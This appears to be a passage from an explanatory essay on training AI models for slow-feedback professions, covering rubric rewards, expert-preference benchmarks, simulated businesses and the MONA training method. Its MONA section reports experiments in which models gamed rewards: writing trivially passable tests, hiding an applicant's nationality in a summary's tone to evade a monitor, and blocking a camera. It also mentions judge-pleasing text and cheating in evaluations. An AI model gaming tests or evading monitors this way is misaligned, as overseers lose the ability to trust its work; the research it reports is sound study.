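A model trained on these records gets the best possible log score by forecasting 60% survival with the drug and 70% without it. Both forecasts are correct for the patients in the records. But a doctor who used them to choose treatments would withhold a drug that helps everyone. More records of the same kind would not correct the mistake, because these forecasts already get the highest reward.

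Recording how ill the patients are would solve the problem here, but in other cases nobody may know which differences to record. A lesson given to struggling pupils or a law passed during a crisis can look harmful for the same reason. Start-up investing is a partial exception because the records show what happened to the companies a fund rejected, though not how they would have done with its money and advice.

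Randomised trials, such as California's job training trial, could teach a model about the effects of decisions. A trainer could take a model whose knowledge ends before the trial's results, have it forecast the difference between the programme and control groups, and reward it for how closely the forecast matches the actual difference. But few trials run long enough to measure slow outcomes, and they cover only the options that someone chose to test.

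Kelly and colleagues suggest using models with old training cutoffs to simulate how people would have responded to a different policy. The simulated response would be a model's prediction, and there would be no record to check it against because the policy was never adopted.

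## Rubrics, expert approval and simulation in training AI for slow professions

The result of a replayed news event is already known, but a model's new business plan is untested, and if a company tries it, the result may take years. Developers training models for consulting, finance or management therefore need rewards they can compute much sooner, such as a score on a rubric, a professional's preference between two finished pieces of work, or the profit from a simulated business.

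### What the stand-ins measure

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. Its 38 specialists wrote 80 tasks of the kind they might give a junior colleague, each calling for a report of several pages. For each task, the specialist also wrote about 15 to 60 yes-or-no criteria for grading the report and stated how important each one was. One finance task is to write an investment memo on a fund that borrows on the capital markets to pay for vaccinations. One of its criteria is that the memo states that breaking the fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating.

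A rubric becomes a reward when a trainer adds up the criteria that a piece of work meets, usually giving more weight to the important ones:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here c is 1 if the work meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight. A language model can mark the work, so the reward arrives almost at once.

The specialists applied their criteria very consistently. When two more experts re-marked part of the data, agreement was 0.912 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Narrow questions make agreement easier, since two experts who agree that a memo mentions the credit rating may still disagree about whether the fund is a good investment. Choosing the criteria took much of the judgement, and reviewers asked for improvements to 41.4% of them. The specialists had an average of 5.24 years' experience since their highest degree, so a finance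 specialist with that much experience would not yet have seen a ten-year investment through to the end.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) instead compares whole pieces of work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task is based on a professional's actual work, and the tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, professionals from the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by a person and by one or more models. Each comparison took over an hour.

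The best model in the original GDPval paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human experts. In April 2026 OpenAI, which created the test, reported 84.9% for its own GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model it released in September 2026, do not include GDPval.

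A win on GDPval means that a professional who had just read both documents preferred the model's. It doesn't measure what would happen to a client who acted on that document. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, private information or conversations with other people. It values each task by multiplying the time an expert needs by the occupation's median wage, so the value doesn't depend on whether the resulting memo saves or ruins the client.

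Two human graders agreed on 71% of comparisons. If we ignore ties and assume that each grader independently picks the work most of the profession would prefer with probability q, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71, and q is about 82%. A majority of three graders would pick that work about 92% of the time. Extra graders can therefore remove much of the noise, but they cannot correct a mistake that the whole profession makes.

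Model judges cost less than human graders. An automated grader that OpenAI trained agreed with human graders 66% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) credits an AI system with a dollar value whenever a model judge rates its work at least as good as the expert's. Three candidate judges agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons, but models may agree partly because they overlook the same flaws.

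A simulated business measures work by its simulated results instead of by opinions about it. In Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson of the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, a model runs a vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets the prices. A formula calculates sales from the price, the season, the weather and the day of the week. The score is the value of the cash and unsold stock at the end.

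In a simulated business, months of trading pass in hours, so there is hardly any verification delay. In the original tests, the best model averaged about $2,200, compared with $844 for a person who tried once, but its results varied widely between runs. Some runs collapsed after a model misread a delivery date and acted as if goods had arrived when they had not. The score measures whether a model can run a simple business consistently over a long period, but not how it would cope with a new competitor or a change in taste that the simulation's formula leaves out. A model trained on the simulation might also mainly learn that formula.

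### A memo that scores 95% and fails

Suppose that in October 2026 a British maker of bakery ovens asks a model whether to start selling in Spain. The model writes two memos. Memo A recommends buying a Spanish distributor for £12 million. Memo B recommends selling through an independent dealer for six months first, at a cost of £400,000. An experienced consultant has written this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
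|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates the market from two independent sources | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Compares at least three ways of entering it | 4 | Yes | No |
| Projects cash flow under three levels of demand | 5 | Yes | No |
| Names the main risks and a response to each | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends a course of action with dates | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a source for every figure | 1 | No | Yes |
| Score | 20 | 95% | 55% |

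The company buys the distributor. By the autumn of 2028 the distributor's founder has retired, and its two largest customers, who had always dealt with him personally, have left. The business is worth £3 million. Memo A had listed the loss of large customers as a risk and suggested long contracts, which earned it full marks on that criterion. Nobody had spoken to the customers, and the rubric had no criterion for doing so.

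If a trainer used these scores as rewards, the model would have become more likely to write memos like A two years before the purchase failed. A single failure does not discredit the rubric, since a good plan can have bad luck. To learn whether the rubric is any use, someone would have to score many memos, wait for the results and calculate the correlation ρ between the two. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the number of results needed is about:

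$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}\rho}\right)^2 + 3$$

This gives 85 independent results for a correlation of 0.3, 194 for 0.2 and about 780 for 0.1. A large consulting firm could collect 85 and would have to wait for them only once, whereas training on outcomes requires a wait after every batch. The main obstacle is that companies rarely act on memos they think are bad, so low-scoring memos would have no results, just as rejected drug candidates have none.

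### Trials that waited for results

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of AI advice on business performance among 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half, chosen at random, could consult a mentor built on GPT-4 through WhatsApp, while the others received a standard business guide. The researchers then followed sales and profits for five months.

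On average, the mentor made no detectable difference. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained roughly 15% to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, while those with weaker businesses lost roughly 8% to 10%. An exploratory analysis of the messages suggested that the second group had asked for help with harder problems. A grader who read only the advice could easily have missed this difference, because it depended on who received the advice.

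A trial with about 320 people in each group and no adjustment for earlier results has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations, so this trial may have missed a smaller benefit from the mentor. Five months is also too short to judge advice about a new product or a second shop.

The agreement figures from ProfBench and GDPval compare graders with other graders, so they do not show whether well-graded work turns out well. Research funding provides some evidence on expert grades more generally. Li and Agha (2015) compared the scores that expert panels gave to more than 130,000 funded American medical research grants with what the projects later produced. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents. Citations are also a proxy, but this suggests that expert grades can contain information about results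 that are years away. However, the applicants were people who had not written millions of practice proposals to learn what the panels rewarded, so the finding may not carry over to AI trained on expert grades.

Grades of AI-written proposals may be less reliable than grades of human-written ones. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang compared research ideas from a language model with ideas from human experts. Reviewers had rated the model's ideas higher on paper. Forty-three researchers then each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and reviewers judged the finished projects. Scores for the model's ideas fell much further than scores for the experts' ideas, which eliminated the model's lead. The study is small and still relies on reviewers' opinions, but those reviewers could see experimental results.

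### When the grade becomes the reward

Training can greatly raise the judged quality of a model's work. In *WorkFactory* (2026), WorkPilot-4B, a small model trained for professional tasks, earned a rating of 1375 in blind comparisons by a model judge. Qwen3.5-4B, a general model of similar size, earned 661. Under the usual formula for such ratings, which come from chess, the judge would prefer WorkPilot's work about 98% of the time. The judge is instructed to assess correctness, completeness, usability and professional quality, using only the files it is given.

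Some gains of this kind come from pleasing the judge. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) note that models trained on human preferences for creative writing often add long explanations of how well the text meets the request, even when it does not. They instead use a judge that compares two texts, writes a critique and scores each text out of 10. During training, the model writes a group of texts and an algorithm picks one at random as the reference. Texts that beat the reference earn +1 and the others −1. They report that this resists gaming better than a single score does. But they trained the judge on people's preferences, so it can reward only what readers like.

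On long tasks, a model can also take an early step that makes a later one easier to fake. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), a training method that removes the incentive to do this.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward plus the rewards that follow, reduced by a factor γ for each step of distance:

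$$r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

MONA credits it only with:

$$r_t^{I} + r_t^{A}$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The model gets no credit for rewards that an action leads to later, so training encourages long-range plans only if the overseer expects them to work. The overseer may be a person or a model and may take any amount of time, even commissioning a research project, but must not look at what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues designed this rule for safety, but it also means that training does not have to wait for slow outcomes.

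The researchers tested MONA on three tasks. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and another if its program passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass. Its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.

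In another task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based on the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than was possible without using nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and to base its decision on the tone. After training with MONA, it scored about as well as possible without that information, and changing the nationality in an application did not affect its performance.

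The last task was a simple grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected the first box going in. Agents trained to plan further ahead blocked the camera and scored with both boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the MONA agent behaved as intended less consistently, and it did best when allowed to plan somewhat further ahead.

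Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on consequences. In the loan task, a fixed copy of the decision-making model read each summary, and its decision determined how much approval the summary received. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the copy. Seeing results would make the overseer's judgement more accurate, but it would also give the model something new to exploit. As a compromise, the rule allows the overseer to learn from earlier decisions by other people, while the model earns no reward from the consequences of its own.

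An AI trained with MONA misses good plans that its overseer cannot recognise. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players thought was a blunder and recognised as brilliant only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move. AlphaGo could learn from the final result of each game, but in a slow profession the overseer may have to judge plans without having seen enough results to become good at it. Kahneman and Klein distrust experts in that situation.

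The selection formula from drug discovery gives a rough estimate of the loss. If an overseer's opinions have a correlation of 0.3 with results, the overseer's favorite of 16 proposals will be 0.53 standard deviations better than average, compared with 1.77 under perfect foresight. Approval from a mediocre judge is still useful, provided the proposals do not exploit the judge's mistakes.

The method also cannot prevent a single action, such as handing in a persuasive memo, from fooling the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because monitoring could still catch most bad behaviour and the method might not be worth the loss of performance.

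### Does checking cost more when results are slow?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that companies will soon find slow work cheap to automate and expensive to check. They give each task two costs:

$$c_A = \frac{\mathcal{H}}{K_C\,(A + K_{IP})} \qquad\qquad c_H = \frac{w(S)\; t_{fb}}{S}$$

The cost of automating a task (c_A) rises with the task's complexity (ℋ) and falls as computing power (K_C), public knowledge (A) and private knowledge (K_IP) increase. The cost of verifying the work (c_H) is the expert's wage (w) multiplied by the feedback delay (t_fb) and divided by the expert's experience (S). More computing power lowers the cost of automation without changing the cost of verification.

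A company can use AI safely when automation costs less than the wage and verification costs less than the company can justify spending on it. If only the first is true, Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to go ahead anyway, because they keep the gains while others share the risk. As evidence, they point out that the first uses to catch on were chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code, whose output a person can check in seconds. But those uses also had plenty of training data and did little damage when they went wrong, which could also explain why they caught on first.

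The formula makes the cost of checking proportional to the delay. Catalini and colleagues do not mean that an expert works ten times as long on a ten-year decision. The delay represents the period during which the expert is responsible for a mistake that nobody has discovered. Whether this cost is proportional depends on what happens in the meantime, as in these illustrative cases:

| Cost | 1-year delay | 10-year delay | Ratio |
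|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's time to read the work | 5 hours | 5 hours | 1 |
| Chance of a failure, at 5% a year | 5% | 40% | 8 |
| Bad decisions before the first result, at four a year | 4 | 40 | 10 |
| Total damage, if each year's damage is 20% more than the last | 1 unit | 26 units | 26 |

If a company keeps repeating a decision while it waits for the outcome, it is reasonable to assume that the harm from a mistake is roughly proportional to the delay. This assumption overstates the harm from a mistaken one-off decision and understates the harm from a mistake on which other decisions depend.

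With an early measure, a longer delay need not mean a higher cost, as with early employment in Riverside and viral load for HIV drugs. The formula also omits the number of results and how noisy they are.

Dividing by experience is harder to justify. Catalini and colleagues reason that a veteran can picture how a decision will turn out without waiting for it. That holds if the veteran has seen many decisions turn out, which is least likely where results are slow. Suppose that experience is the number of results seen in a thirty-year career by someone who judges one decision at a time, so that S = 30/t_fb. At a fixed wage, the cost becomes:

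$$c_H = \frac{w\; t_{fb}^2}{30}$$

Lengthening the delay from one year to ten would then raise the cost a hundredfold. Wages may raise it further. Catalini and colleagues expect pay at the top to rise faster than experience. If so, the better expert costs more per check despite working faster.

The formula for the cost of automation has no explicit term for delay, although AI models also need results to learn from. Catalini and colleagues partly allow for this by treating business strategy as a highly complex task whose true outcome is costly to measure. But if slow results also limit the private knowledge in K_IP, automating slow work competently will cost more than the formula suggests. Companies could still produce work that looks competent very cheaply, so the warning about unchecked output holds even if the costs are not proportional to delay.

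### Reasons to expect progress anyway

Models might become good at slow work without training on its results. *h1* suggests that practice on short problems can help with longer ones. The researchers linked school arithmetic problems so that each answer became part of the next question, and they rewarded only the final answer. For example, a babysitter's pay determined the price of a wallet, and the amount still needed to buy it determined the length of a letter.

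The starting model solved 83% of single problems but only 20% of three-problem chains. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 57% of those chains, so linking the problems added difficulty. After training on chains that gradually lengthened to five problems, it solved 9.8% of five-problem chains, up from 3.6%. It also solved 3.5% of six-problem chains, up from zero, although it had never trained on that length. Its score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 5.1% to 10.5%. The same amount of training on single problems alone, or on five-problem chains alone, hardly helped.

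In every chain the links were simple arithmetic, and a program could check the final answer immediately. For compound A, nobody knows whether shrinking a tumour in 2030 will keep a patient alive in 2037, so a trainer could not build a longer problem from shorter ones without assuming an answer to that question.

The growth of task horizons is the best-known reason for optimism. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, defines a model's task horizon as the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. In METR's January 2026 table, the estimated horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours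 or more, the limit of what its tasks can measure reliably.

Longer time horizons should help with slow professions, since a model that can work for 16 hours can research a market much more thoroughly than one limited to four minutes. But METR measures these horizons on software tasks, which it can score as soon as the model finishes. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. If a model can mislead evaluators about a program they can run, its advice on a ten-year investment will be even harder to check.

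Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, also uses text about decisions whose results are already known, including company histories, trial reports, accident inquiries and memoirs. Catalini and colleagues expect experts to add to this text by recording what they know for companies that train AI. GPT-4o's success at picking start-up founders without special training suggests that models can use such lessons, although some of that success may have come from training text that revealed the outcomes.

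However, general reading did not make Qwen3-32B a good forecaster until it also trained on the outcomes of recent events. The written record is also uneven, because biographers write about successful companies, while most failed companies close without anyone recording why. Like any other source of results, the record is delayed. A model trained in 2026 can learn from accounts of how the acquisitions of 2016 turned out, but for most of those made in 2024, the record contains little beyond the reasons people gave for them.
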